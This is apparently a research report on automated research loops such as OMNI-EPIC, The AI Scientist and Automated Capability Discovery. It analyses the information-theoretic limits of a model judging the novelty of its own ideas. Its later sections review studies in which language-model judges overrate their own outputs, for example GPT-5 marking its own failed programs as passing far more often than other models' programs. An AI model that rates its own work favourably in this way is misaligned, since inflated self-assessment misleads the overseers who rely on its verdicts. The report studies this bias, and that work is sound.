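GPT-4 could propose only tasks that fit the kitchen it was given. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) loosened that restriction by having a model write each task as a Python program that includes the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. The learner is a simulated wheeled robot.

Claude 3 Opus proposes each new task after receiving up to five learned and five failed tasks, all similar to one that the program has picked at random from the archive. Once Claude has described the task and written its code, GPT-4o compares it with the ten most similar tasks in the archive, writes a short justification and answers yes or no on whether it is interesting. The program discards the task if the answer is no. Otherwise the robot trains on it, and the task enters the archive whether or not the robot succeeds.

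Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for the second check. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the proposer cannot take the whole archive into account. They also observe that evaluating a solution is often easier for models than producing a good one. They compare the procedure to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then checks the literature to see whether it is new.

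The first reason is sound. The second applies better to quality than to novelty, because an idea may be easy to come up with but hard to show is new. The comparison with a literature check is also inexact, because a researcher searches other people's work while OMNI-EPIC searches its own archive.

The judge's standard is lenient. Under its prompt, a task needs to meet only one of several criteria to count as interesting, including novelty, surprise, usefulness and being fun to watch. In the training run in the paper's main text, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected only 1.

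In the paper's comparison with human judgment, fifty participants watched videos of the robot and said whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time, but they did not rate whether the tasks were interesting.

Faldor and colleagues score progress by counting the tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solves, and that a foundation model calls interesting when comparing them with tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC's score kept rising for as long as they ran it. But the score was the same with and without the interest condition, so that condition excluded no tasks. It therefore adds little evidence that the tasks were interesting beyond the judgments that had already admitted them.

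A second measure, which doesn't rely on verdicts, counts how many cells the tasks fill on a map made from embeddings. OMNI-EPIC's tasks filled significantly more cells than those from a version that lacked both the request for interesting tasks in the proposer's prompt and the second check. Because both were removed together, the comparison can't show how much the second check contributed. In a separate trial, Faldor and colleagues kept the request for interesting tasks but removed the one for learnable tasks, and the robot learned none of the resulting tasks.

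They also concede that the tasks may resemble some in the models' training data, although an online search didn't find the same ones. People did that search after the run, and it was the only step that compared the tasks with anything outside the archive.

### Research ideas that arrive with their own scores

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies the archive method to machine-learning research. People provide a research direction and working code for a small experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The system then proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, at less than $15 per paper.

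The language model reads the archive and proposes a new research direction. Each idea consists of a description, an experiment plan, and the model's own numerical scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The model also rereads and revises the idea over several rounds. In the street-tree example, the proposer would submit the soil treatment with its own score of 8 already attached. A separate judge with its own prompt could at least assess the idea without seeing the reasoning that produced it.

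In the next step, the model can search the web and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and the system discards any idea too similar to existing work. This check could catch the forestry trial, but the language model still runs the search and decides what counts as too similar. If the forestry institute described its treatment in words that the model doesn't search for, the check will miss the trial. Outside evaluators have since found established ideas among those the AI Scientist had labeled new.

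After the experiments, another automated judge, which uses GPT-4o, scores the finished paper according to the guidelines of a major machine-learning conference. The scores can go into the archive, where they influence later proposals. Lu and colleagues tested this judge on 500 papers with known outcomes that researchers had submitted to a conference in 2022.

| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
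|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 31% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 39% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight. The human figures come from an experiment at a different conference, so the comparison is approximate. The automated reviewer was nearly twice as likely as the human reviewers to accept a paper that should have been rejected, which is the more harmful error in a loop that builds on what it accepts. The test measured judgments of overall quality on papers written by people, so it does not show how well the reviewer recognises an old idea, or how it treats papers from a system built on a similar model.

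*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Nature*, has since brought the system wider attention and presents it as a pipeline for the entire scientific process.

### A model that writes, sits and marks its own tests

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses the same kind of loop to find out what language models can and cannot do. A "scientist" model invents tests for a "subject" model, and the same model can serve as both.

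The scientist sees earlier tests from the archive and writes a new one as a short program with two questions, instructions and a scoring rule. It can revise the test up to five times after seeing how the subject did. A novelty judge then receives the test with its five nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether the test is "interestingly new". The judge's prompt lists the topic, the difficulty, the ability being tested and whether the subject succeeded as possible considerations.

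In the main experiment, GPT-4o was the scientist, the subject and the novelty judge. The judge's prompt begins with "You have just generated the task family". After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 tests. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, while GPT-4o remained the novelty judge to keep the standard the same. That archive reached 2,873 tests.

GPT-4o admitted more than twice as many of Claude's tests as of its own. A crude preference for its own work would not produce this result, but a subtler one could still be present. Claude's tests also covered more topics (46 clusters, compared with 25 for GPT-4o's), and some proposals may have failed for reasons other than novelty.

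At the end of the main experiment, the judge was still accepting about 20% of new proposals. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had not yet exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. But the judge may equally have been lenient. Lu and colleagues can't rule this out from their survey of human participants, because they did not ask about novelty. The participants considered 92.2% of the tests clear and valid and largely agreed with the automatic marking, which was slightly too generous.

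How much of the process is independent of GPT-4o depends on the type of question. If a question has one correct answer, ordinary code can check it, so GPT-4o's opinion of its own reply doesn't affect the result. The system used such checks to find that GPT-4o sometimes failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. For open questions, such as writing a short story, GPT-4o also grades the answers, so it may have written the test, approved it as new, answered it and graded the answer. The paper presents one answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, even though it describes a pyramid that is 3 units high from base to apex and also has a total height of 5 units.

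Testing a different model brings in more information. When GPT-4o tested Llama 3-8B, it could not have read about that model's failures, because its training data ended in October 2023 and that version of Llama dates from July 2024. Lu and colleagues call the failures genuine discoveries for GPT-4o but acknowledge that such failures were already known in smaller models. In Boden's terms, the failures were psychologically new to GPT-4o but mostly not historically new.

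### Where outside evidence enters

Most of the outside signals in these systems don't measure what the judge is asked to assess. A game can show that an agent has learned to collect coal, but not that coal was the most interesting thing to collect next. A subject's wrong answer shows that a test is hard for it, but not that nobody has used the test before. Only the AI Scientist's literature search gives direct evidence about whether someone else had the idea first. AutoDiscovery, another automated research system, instead judges an idea by how much the result of its experiment surprises the model.

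| System | Proposer | Judge of interest | What proposer and judge share | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI in Crafter | The researchers, with a fixed list | GPT-3 | No model | The agent's success rates in the game |
| OMNI in the kitchen | GPT-4 | GPT-4, in the same reply | Model, prompt and reply | The simulator's record of the agent, checked against conditions that GPT-4 wrote |
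| OMNI-EPIC | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus when proposing, then GPT-4o | The archive; for the first judgment, also the model | The robot's behaviour in a physics simulator, with a success check written by a model |
| The AI Scientist | A language model | The same model | Model, archive and reasoning | Published papers, which the model searches and compares, and later the experimental results |
| Automated Capability Discovery | GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | The archive; with GPT-4o as proposer, also the model | The answers of a different subject model, if there is one, and code that marks questions with one correct answer |

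## What follows when a model's own predictions measure the novelty of its ideas

Hughes and colleagues define novelty by an observer's predictions, whereas the language-model judges in OMNI and its successors answer a prompt. A developer could follow the definition more literally by scoring each idea by its surprisal under the model that wrote it and keeping the highest-scoring ones. This loop is simple enough to analyse exactly.

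### Scoring independent ideas

Suppose a model's ideas about dying street trees fall into six kinds, and each request is independent of earlier ones. In the invented figures below, p is the probability that the model proposes a given kind, and q is that kind's share of ideas in the research field.

| Kind of idea | Model's probability (p) | Surprisal to the model | Share of the field's ideas (q) |
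|---|---|---|---|
| Watering | 0.40 | 1.32 bits | 0.2 |
| Mulch | 0.30 | 1.74 bits | 0.2 |
| Choice of species | 0.20 | 2.32 bits | 0.2 |
| Soil life | 0.08 | 3.64 bits | 0.2 |
| Road salt | 0.019 | 5.72 bits | 0.1 |
| Leaking gas pipes | 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 0.1 |

The average surprisal of the model's own ideas is the sum of these surprisals, each multiplied by its probability. This quantity is the *entropy* of p:

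H(p) = Σ p log₂(1/p) = 1.92 bits

Ideas about gas pipes have by far the highest surprisal, but the model proposes one only once in a thousand requests, so they add 0.01 bits to the average. A batch of 1,000 proposals has a 37% chance of containing none.

The average never rises, because the ten-thousandth idea comes from the same probabilities as the first. The loop therefore fails the novelty condition, which requires artifacts to keep getting harder to predict. It also fails the learnability condition, because the model already has those probabilities and a longer history doesn't change its predictions.

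The field's ideas average 3.37 bits under the model's predictions, because researchers often work on kinds of ideas that the model rarely proposes. The next table adds the averages for an observer who predicts with the field's shares, q.

| Source of the ideas | Average surprisal under p | Average surprisal under q |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.92 bits | 2.34 bits |
| The field | 3.37 bits | 2.52 bits |

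Each source's ideas have the lowest average surprisal under its own probabilities, so on average no outside observer can predict a model's ideas better than the model does. This follows from Gibbs' inequality, which shows that no predictor can achieve a lower average surprisal on random draws from a distribution p than p itself.

Individual scores can also mislead. The loop gives its highest score, 9.97 bits, to ideas about gas pipes, even though a tenth of the field's ideas are already about them. A high surprisal under p shows only that the model rarely proposes an idea. If the loop treats that score as evidence of novelty in the world, its top-scoring idea may be a false novelty.

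### Selecting the most surprising ideas

A loop can keep only its more surprising ideas. If it keeps those with a surprisal above 5 bits, one proposal in fifty qualifies, and the average surprisal of the kept ideas is 5.93 bits. The average rises only once and then stays level, and no threshold can raise it above 9.97 bits.

Selecting ideas by surprisal also favors noise, because surprisal adds up over every part of a proposal, including the parts that don't matter. Suppose the model attaches a random three-digit plot number to an idea about watering. Each digit has a probability of one tenth and adds 3.32 bits, so the number raises the proposal's score from 1.32 to 11.29 bits, above that of a gas-pipe idea with no number attached. Using perplexity instead would reduce the effect of length, but a short jumble of words could then score highest. The method of Wen and colleagues, which measures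 the surprisal of an idea through multiple-choice questions, should remove much of the noise in the wording, but it can't remove an arbitrary choice that is part of the idea.

Surprisal is more informative for texts that come from outside the model. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used five open models to calculate the perplexity of more than two million papers published just after the models were trained. On average, perplexity was higher for papers that a panel of scientists had nominated as surprising than for papers the panel considered unsurprising. Replacing words in the abstracts with synonyms changed the scores only slightly, so perplexity reflected more than phrasing.

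Perplexity was still a poor guide to quality. The papers with the highest perplexity were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. In a set of about 8,000 conference papers, perplexity rose with reviewers' average ratings, but the correlation was as low as 0.03 for at least one model. In the humanities, though, the most celebrated work had the lowest perplexity. All these papers were written by people, who presumably discarded most of their nonsense before submitting anything, whereas a model's raw proposals have not been screened in this way.

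### Ideas that build on one another

Real loops put the archive into the prompt, so their ideas aren't independent. Dependence alone satisfies both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions, even if the ideas are worthless. The derivation that follows is original to this report.

Let each idea be a single number. Each new number equals the last one plus a random step, which the program draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Mathematicians call this sequence a Gaussian random walk. The observer is the program itself, so it knows the rule perfectly. It has seen the numbers up to x(t) and has to predict a later one, x(T):

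x(T) = x(t) + the sum of T − t random steps

Since the steps average zero, the best prediction is x(t). The variances of independent steps add up, so the expected squared error of that prediction is

E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

If t is fixed, the loss grows without limit as T increases, which satisfies the novelty condition. If T is fixed, the loss falls as t approaches T, which satisfies the learnability condition. The walk is therefore open-ended for its own program. Surprisal gives the same result as squared error, because the average surprisal, ½ log₂(2πe(T − t)), also increases with T − t. The earlier example losses for this definition (3, 4 and 5 after two artifacts) are the losses of this walk.

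Yet the program has learned nothing about trees or anything else in the world. It had the rule from the start, and the steps are random draws unconnected to any outside fact. Schmidhuber's measure of interest would stay at zero because the predictor never improves. A loop that scored each number as it arrived would also detect nothing unusual, because the expected loss one step ahead is always 1, even though predictions further ahead get worse.

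Both conditions can be met even when the numbers have a limited range, as with a two-position switch that a program flips with a probability of 0.1 every minute. For an observer who has just seen the switch, the average surprisal of its position is 0.47 bits one minute ahead, 0.68 bits two minutes ahead and 0.80 bits three minutes ahead. The average keeps rising towards 1 bit without reaching it, and a more recent look at the switch always lowers it. The switch therefore satisfies both conditions, although it only turns on and off. Sigaud and colleagues' definition would exclude it, because no new position can appear once the observer has seen both.

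A proposer that keeps making random changes to its latest idea would behave much like the walk. It might move from watering at night to watering at dawn, then to watering with rainwater, and end up far from where it began. Nobody could have predicted the later ideas at the start, and each would make sense given the one before, but that doesn't show that any of them would save a tree.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise the same objection in general form in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that improves its performance. They propose to measure the *bit-equivalent* of a reward, the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that reward on average. An environment counts as open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its reward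 in proportion to time.

The requirement is strict. If an agent chooses among eight soil treatments, naming the best one takes 3 bits. However long the agent experiments, the bit-equivalent of its reward can't exceed 3, so the environment isn't open-ended. The measure also assumes an environment that gives rewards, which a loop that never tests its ideas doesn't have.

### What a closed loop cannot find out

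The random walk gains no information about the world because none enters it. A language model starts with a great deal of information from its training, but a closed loop can't add to it. The reason is a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. Let W be a fact about the world, M the trained model together with its starting prompt, and Y everything the loop writes. If W can influence Y only through M, then

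I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

Here I stands for *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If neither the model nor the prompt contains any information about the forestry institute's trial, repeated proposing and judging will not reveal it.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that train on their own output. This training loop can't systematically gain information about its target without an independent signal, such as new human data, feedback from an environment or a fixed verifier. The paper also describes a loop in which the judge's critiques looked plausible at every step while quality steadily collapsed.

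Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, used surprisal to track how quickly a loop of this kind runs out of new material. One part of their system writes mathematics problems. Another part answers each problem several times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Both parts then train on the results. To compare two rounds, Wang and colleagues fitted a small language model to the text of the earlier round. They then subtracted the average surprisal of the old text from that of the new text. If the small model fits the old text exactly, the difference equals

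KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal from predicting new text with the old probabilities. The other two terms give the change in entropy.

In a 15-round run, this difference reached zero at round 3. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by the end. Over the same period, the average number of distinct correct solutions in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. In the six methods Wang and colleagues examined, the difference fell below their alarm threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

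The measure therefore works well as a warning that a loop has stopped producing anything new. It is weaker evidence of discovery, because the entropy term also rises when the text merely becomes more random. The street-tree loop changes its archive but not its model, so it wouldn't lose accuracy in the same way. It still has no more outside information than these loops do.

### Why judging its own answers can still improve a model

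Models sometimes improve by assessing their own answers, which is puzzling if the process adds no information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement as *sharpening*. A model may be able to produce a good answer but rarely do so. Finding the most probable complete answer to a prompt can be extremely hard because there are so many possible texts, but calculating the probability of an answer already written is easy.

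A program can use this difference by drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest log-probability. Huang and colleagues tested the method with 50 draws on seven models and six tasks. It was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Sharpening the model by training it on the winning answers adds no new information, but it makes the model more likely to produce those answers without a search.

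Surprisal is negative log-probability, so sharpening favours the ideas that a novelty loop would reject. In the street-tree example, the most probable of five proposals is about watering 92% of the time. Choosing the least probable of the five doesn't solve the problem, because a program can select only from what the model has proposed, and 90% of the time none of the five is about road salt or gas pipes.

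Huang and colleagues prove a related limit. In the worst case, the number of samples needed for sharpening grows at least in proportion to the average of 1/π, where π is the model's probability of producing the target answer. The value of 1/π is 2.5 for watering and would be 1,000 if the target were a gas-pipe idea.

Repeated training makes the imbalance worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In the ideal case, each update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by a constant, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose the constant is 2 and watering is the majority answer. Over three updates, the probability of a watering idea rises from 0.40 to 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84, while the probability of a gas-pipe idea falls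 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,800.

He and colleagues also trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only 3 problems. On the other 22, training strengthened its initial preference. This is useful if the initial preference is usually correct, but it is a disadvantage when the goal is novelty, because familiar ideas gain probability.

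### When checking is easier than proposing

Sharpening depends on the model being better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from model f. Model g scores the answers, and a program keeps or gives more weight to those with high scores. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting improvement:

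gap(f, g) = J(f's answers, reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

If 40% of a model's answers are correct and 55% of those that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of zero means the check is no better than discarding answers at random.

Song and colleagues found large differences between tasks. In one experiment, models tried to solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, which take much less work to check than to solve. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and using its own verdicts to select answers improved the result by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

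On factual questions, the 72-billion-parameter model was right 41% of the time, but its gap was less than one percentage point. The smaller models' gaps were also close to zero. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a factual question and checking the answer both depend on whether the model learned the relevant fact in training.

Judging novelty involves both kinds of task. Working out that an idea follows directly from two entries in the archive resembles checking a puzzle, so a capable model may well notice something that it missed while proposing. Whether a forestry institute has already published the idea is a factual question. The Sudoku result gives little reason to expect the model to do better there, since it will often lack the same fact when judging as when proposing. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed proposal might help the model recall a paper that a short question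 wouldn't, but Song and colleagues' result gives no reason to assume that it will.

The gap is also hard to measure for research ideas. Calculating J requires correct answers, which exist for Sudoku but usually not for the novelty of a new proposal. When Song and colleagues measured the gap on school mathematics, repeated self-improvement reduced it almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance of finding at least one correct answer among many attempts also fell, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers.

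### Results that a model cannot predict without computing them

The entropy argument assumes that an observer needs no computation to know its own probabilities. Real programs have limited time, and this is the best argument for letting a model judge its own ideas. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a program that contains those rules may still need a long search to find it, and its first guess may give that move a very low probability. Likewise, a mathematician can derive an unexpected theorem from axioms without any outside information.

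Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a theory of information for observers with limited computing time. Consider every program that can predict some data X within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises the sum of two numbers of bits, namely its own length and the average surprisal of the data:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

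The average surprisal under P* is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data, the part the observer can't predict in the time available. The length of P* is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can extract.

Computation can create information for an observer of this kind. A pseudorandom generator, for instance, is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string. With a 128-bit seed, the string's ordinary entropy can't exceed 128 bits, even if the string is a million bits long. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe, no observer with a realistic amount of time can predict the string much better than chance. The string's time-bounded entropy is then close to a million bits. Its epiplexity stays tiny, because the string contains almost no structure the observer could learn.

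Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the distinction with rows of 64 cells. Each cell is on or off, and a fixed rule updates it according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict how a row would look after 48 updates. The models soon learned to predict rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results look random, but kept improving on rule 54. A loop that rewarded surprisal would favour rule 30, where there is nothing for the models to learn, whereas epiplexity is highest for rule 54.

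This theory answers part of the objection to self-observation. A model can make a quick prediction, then run a program or construct a proof and compare the result with that prediction. The prediction and the result come from different amounts of computation, so the 1.92-bit limit on independent samples doesn't apply. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned chess strategy from the rules alone. What it learned takes up megabytes, although the rules and the training procedure are short.

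But AlphaZero and AlphaGo can check their results against the rules of the game, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid. A model that reasons at length about soil fungi without either kind of check may reach a surprising conclusion because it made a mistake. High epiplexity wouldn't show that the conclusion was useful either, since Finzi and colleagues present it as a measure of structure, not of relevance to any particular task.

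*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reconciles the two positions by explaining that more computation can give better access to the information in a program's inputs, but can't add information they lack. A model may therefore discover by reasoning that its idea follows from known results, but it can't discover by reasoning that the idea appears in a report it has never processed.

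### Why a prompted verdict needs separate tests

The mathematics so far places few constraints on the score that a prompted judge writes. The surprisal of an idea depends on one conditional probability, and the score is a random draw from another:

surprisal = −log₂ p(idea | proposer's prompt)

score drawn from p(score | judge's prompt and idea)

The laws of probability don't connect how likely a model is to propose an idea with the novelty score it gives that idea. Two models could propose the six kinds of street-tree idea with identical probabilities, while one gives every idea an 8 and the other gives high scores only to ideas about gas pipes. Both models' proposals would have an entropy of 1.92 bits, so a developer couldn't tell from the entropy, even if it were calculated perfectly, which judge was in use.

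The data processing inequality applies to written scores, so a verdict can't contain more information about prior art than the model and the prompt contain together. But this is only an upper limit, and a judge that always writes 8 satisfies it while conveying no information. The inequality doesn't determine how close a real judge comes to the limit, or whether its scores tend to be too high or too low.

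The formal work on self-improvement leaves the same question open. Huang and colleagues mention model judges as one possible source of reward, but their main theorems use log-probability. He and colleagues study tasks whose answers a program can verify, so they explicitly exclude general methods in which a model rewards its own open-ended answers.

Song and colleagues compared both types of verdict on school mathematics problems. One method used the probability the model gave the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned and then wrote a score from 1 to 10. The correlations between methods were generally low, and keeping only answers that passed more than one check usually improved the selection. The same model can therefore assess the same answer substantially differently depending on the method a developer uses. To find out how a prompted judge treats new ideas, a developer has to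 test it on ideas whose novelty someone else has already established.

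## Whether models overrate ideas they wrote themselves

On average, a model predicts its own ideas better than any outside observer could. If its novelty ratings followed those predictions, it would rate most of its ideas as routine. In tests, however, language models often rate machine-written research questions as highly original. Both can be true because a prompted rating and a surprisal (a measure of how improbable the model finds a text) are calculated differently, but that doesn't explain why the ratings are so high.

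Suppose a judge gives its own idea about street trees an 8 for novelty, and a panel of foresters would give the same idea a 5. The extra 3 points can come from several places:

score = n + L + M + S + random error

Here n is the idea's novelty by the panel's standard, and L is leniency, which raises the score of every idea. M is a bonus the judge gives to ideas from any language model. Only S, a further bonus for the judge's own ideas, is *self-preference*.

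Separating these terms takes more than one score. Suppose the judge also scores a forester's idea and another model's idea, and the panel would give each of them a 5 as well. If the judge gives the forester's idea a 6 and the other model's a 7, then L, M and S are 1 point each. If it gives all three ideas an 8, the whole surplus is leniency. "Self-preference" describes a pattern in the scores and doesn't imply vanity. In most tests, the judge's prompt doesn't state who wrote each idea.

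### Early measurements

In November 2026, Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported on a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, also judged the results. It judged 11 of its own 15 papers free of research integrity breaches, compared with 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 from Claude Opus 5.5 and none from the other six systems. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra may have favoured its own papers, or they may have been the best.

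To tell these apart, researchers need a separate measure of quality. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human preferences. Their data came from a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. They had eight of the models judge pairs that included one of their own answers, and calculated

Bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people preferred that one)

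A judge has a bias of zero if it agrees with people equally often whether they prefer its own answer or another model's. GPT-4 had the highest bias of the eight models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, it agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 0.945. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or about 0.425, so its bias was 0.52. Three of the eight models had negative values, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

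In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

That choice could reflect a preference for cautious answers, whoever wrote them. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these pairs (88%), and the 278 exceptions may include many close calls. A judge that rewarded some feature common in GPT-4's answers, such as thoroughness, would do well on the 1,960 and badly on the 278 even if it didn't favor its own work.

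Wataoka and colleagues suspected that models favor their own text because it is familiar. They compared the perplexity of the two answers in each pair and found that most models picked the lower-perplexity answer more often than people did. For most models, this tendency was about as strong when neither answer was the judge's own. Since a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, a preference for familiar text would look like self-preference. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which showed the largest self-preference bias, because OpenAI's models didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

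If the same tendency carries over to novelty scores, it would help explain the puzzle. A judge could give a familiar idea a high score because its wording resembles that of a good proposal, even though the model would often produce that idea. The score would then rise with familiarity, when it should fall.

### Telling self-preference from poor judgment

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces human preferences with "gold" verdicts from three strong models that weren't being compared. It measures bias as the share of comparisons a judge awards to itself, minus the share that the gold verdicts award to it. Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold verdicts awarded it 54.5%, so by this measure it slightly underrated itself. It would look biased if its verdicts were compared with Llama's instead, because Llama awarded it only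 50.0%. The gold verdicts are imperfect, since they matched human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

Chen and colleagues also found much less bias in larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, rated its own answers 41.7 percentage points higher than the gold verdicts did, while the 14-billion-parameter version rated its own 2.1 points higher. The bias usually fell when another model rewrote both answers in the same style. For Llama-3.1-8B, it dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

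However, an incompetent judge can also appear biased. If a small model's answers are nearly always worse than its opponent's, and it votes by little more than a coin toss, it will award itself about half the comparisons when it deserves almost none. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it over a better answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again:

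self-preference = P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

In both cases the judge gets the same question and the same better answer. Difficulty should affect both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels out.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the self-preference originally measured exceeded the control. In a test on news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior ones.

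The control also reverses the apparent effect of model size. The figures below are for Qwen2.5 models answering general requests, on data that Chen and colleagues had released.

| Size of the judge (parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answers | Votes for other models' inferior answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
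| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's verdicts were almost random. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a higher share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. A developer who switches to a larger judge may therefore get better verdicts overall but more self-preference.

The matching is imperfect because two inferior answers can still differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only answers from other models that had made the same mistake as the judge, and the results were consistent but less precise. For open-ended tasks, they also relied on models to decide which answer was better. Even so, this is the best evidence that much, but not all, of what earlier studies called self-preference was a general difficulty in judging.

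### Self-preference with objective criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether the bias persists when the judge has no room for taste. The researchers gave judges a list of yes-or-no criteria. In one experiment, a judge had to say whether a program would pass certain tests, and the researchers could check the answer by running the program.

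They looked only at tests that the program failed and counted how often the judge said it had passed. They then divided the judge's error rate on programs it wrote by its average error rate on programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge is lenient toward all programs, both rates rise, so general leniency has little effect on the ratio.

| Judge | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Ratio |
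|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Llama 4 Scout was by far the most lenient of these judges, but it was lenient toward nearly every model's programs. GPT-5 was very accurate on other models' programs but wrong about its own more than a third of the time. When the same model proposes and judges, it judges only its own work, so GPT-5's accuracy on other models' programs would give a developer false confidence.

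GPT-5 fails few tests, and its failures may be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often the twelve judges assessed them correctly. In most groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. It remained above 5 when they compared GPT-5 with each of three other capable models on tests that both models had failed.

These checks don't rule out another explanation. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when writing the program, it may misread the problem in the same way when judging, and so overrate the program without favoring it as its own work. This is just as bad for a loop in which one model proposes and judges ideas, because the verdict still isn't independent of the proposal. A model that proposes an idea because it doesn't know about the forestry institute's trial is likely to approve the idea for the same reason.

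Pombal and colleagues also tested the perplexity explanation on nine models whose probabilities were available. They looked at the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio among these outputs would have fallen to 1. It was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 in an instruction-following test, but 1.48 for programs, so familiarity can't account for all of the effect in programming.

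*Self-recognition*, a judge's ability to identify its own output when asked, did better there. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own. It was 0.72 for those it failed to identify, so the judge was stricter with them than with other models' work. The gap was smaller for medical answers (1.01 and 0.78) and for following instructions (1.16 and 1.09). This is a correlation, and the programs a model identifies most easily may also contain the mistakes it is worst at finding.

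In many research loops, a model doesn't have to recognize its own writing, because the setup already identifies the idea as its own. The AI Scientist's proposer scores its idea in the same process that produces it, and the novelty judge in Automated Capability Discovery receives a prompt stating that it has just generated the test. If this information increases a model's bias toward its own ideas, it would do so in these loops.

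The bias varies by model. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, while Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own mistakes than on those of unrelated models. A developer can't assume that a given judge has the average bias, or even that it favors its own work.

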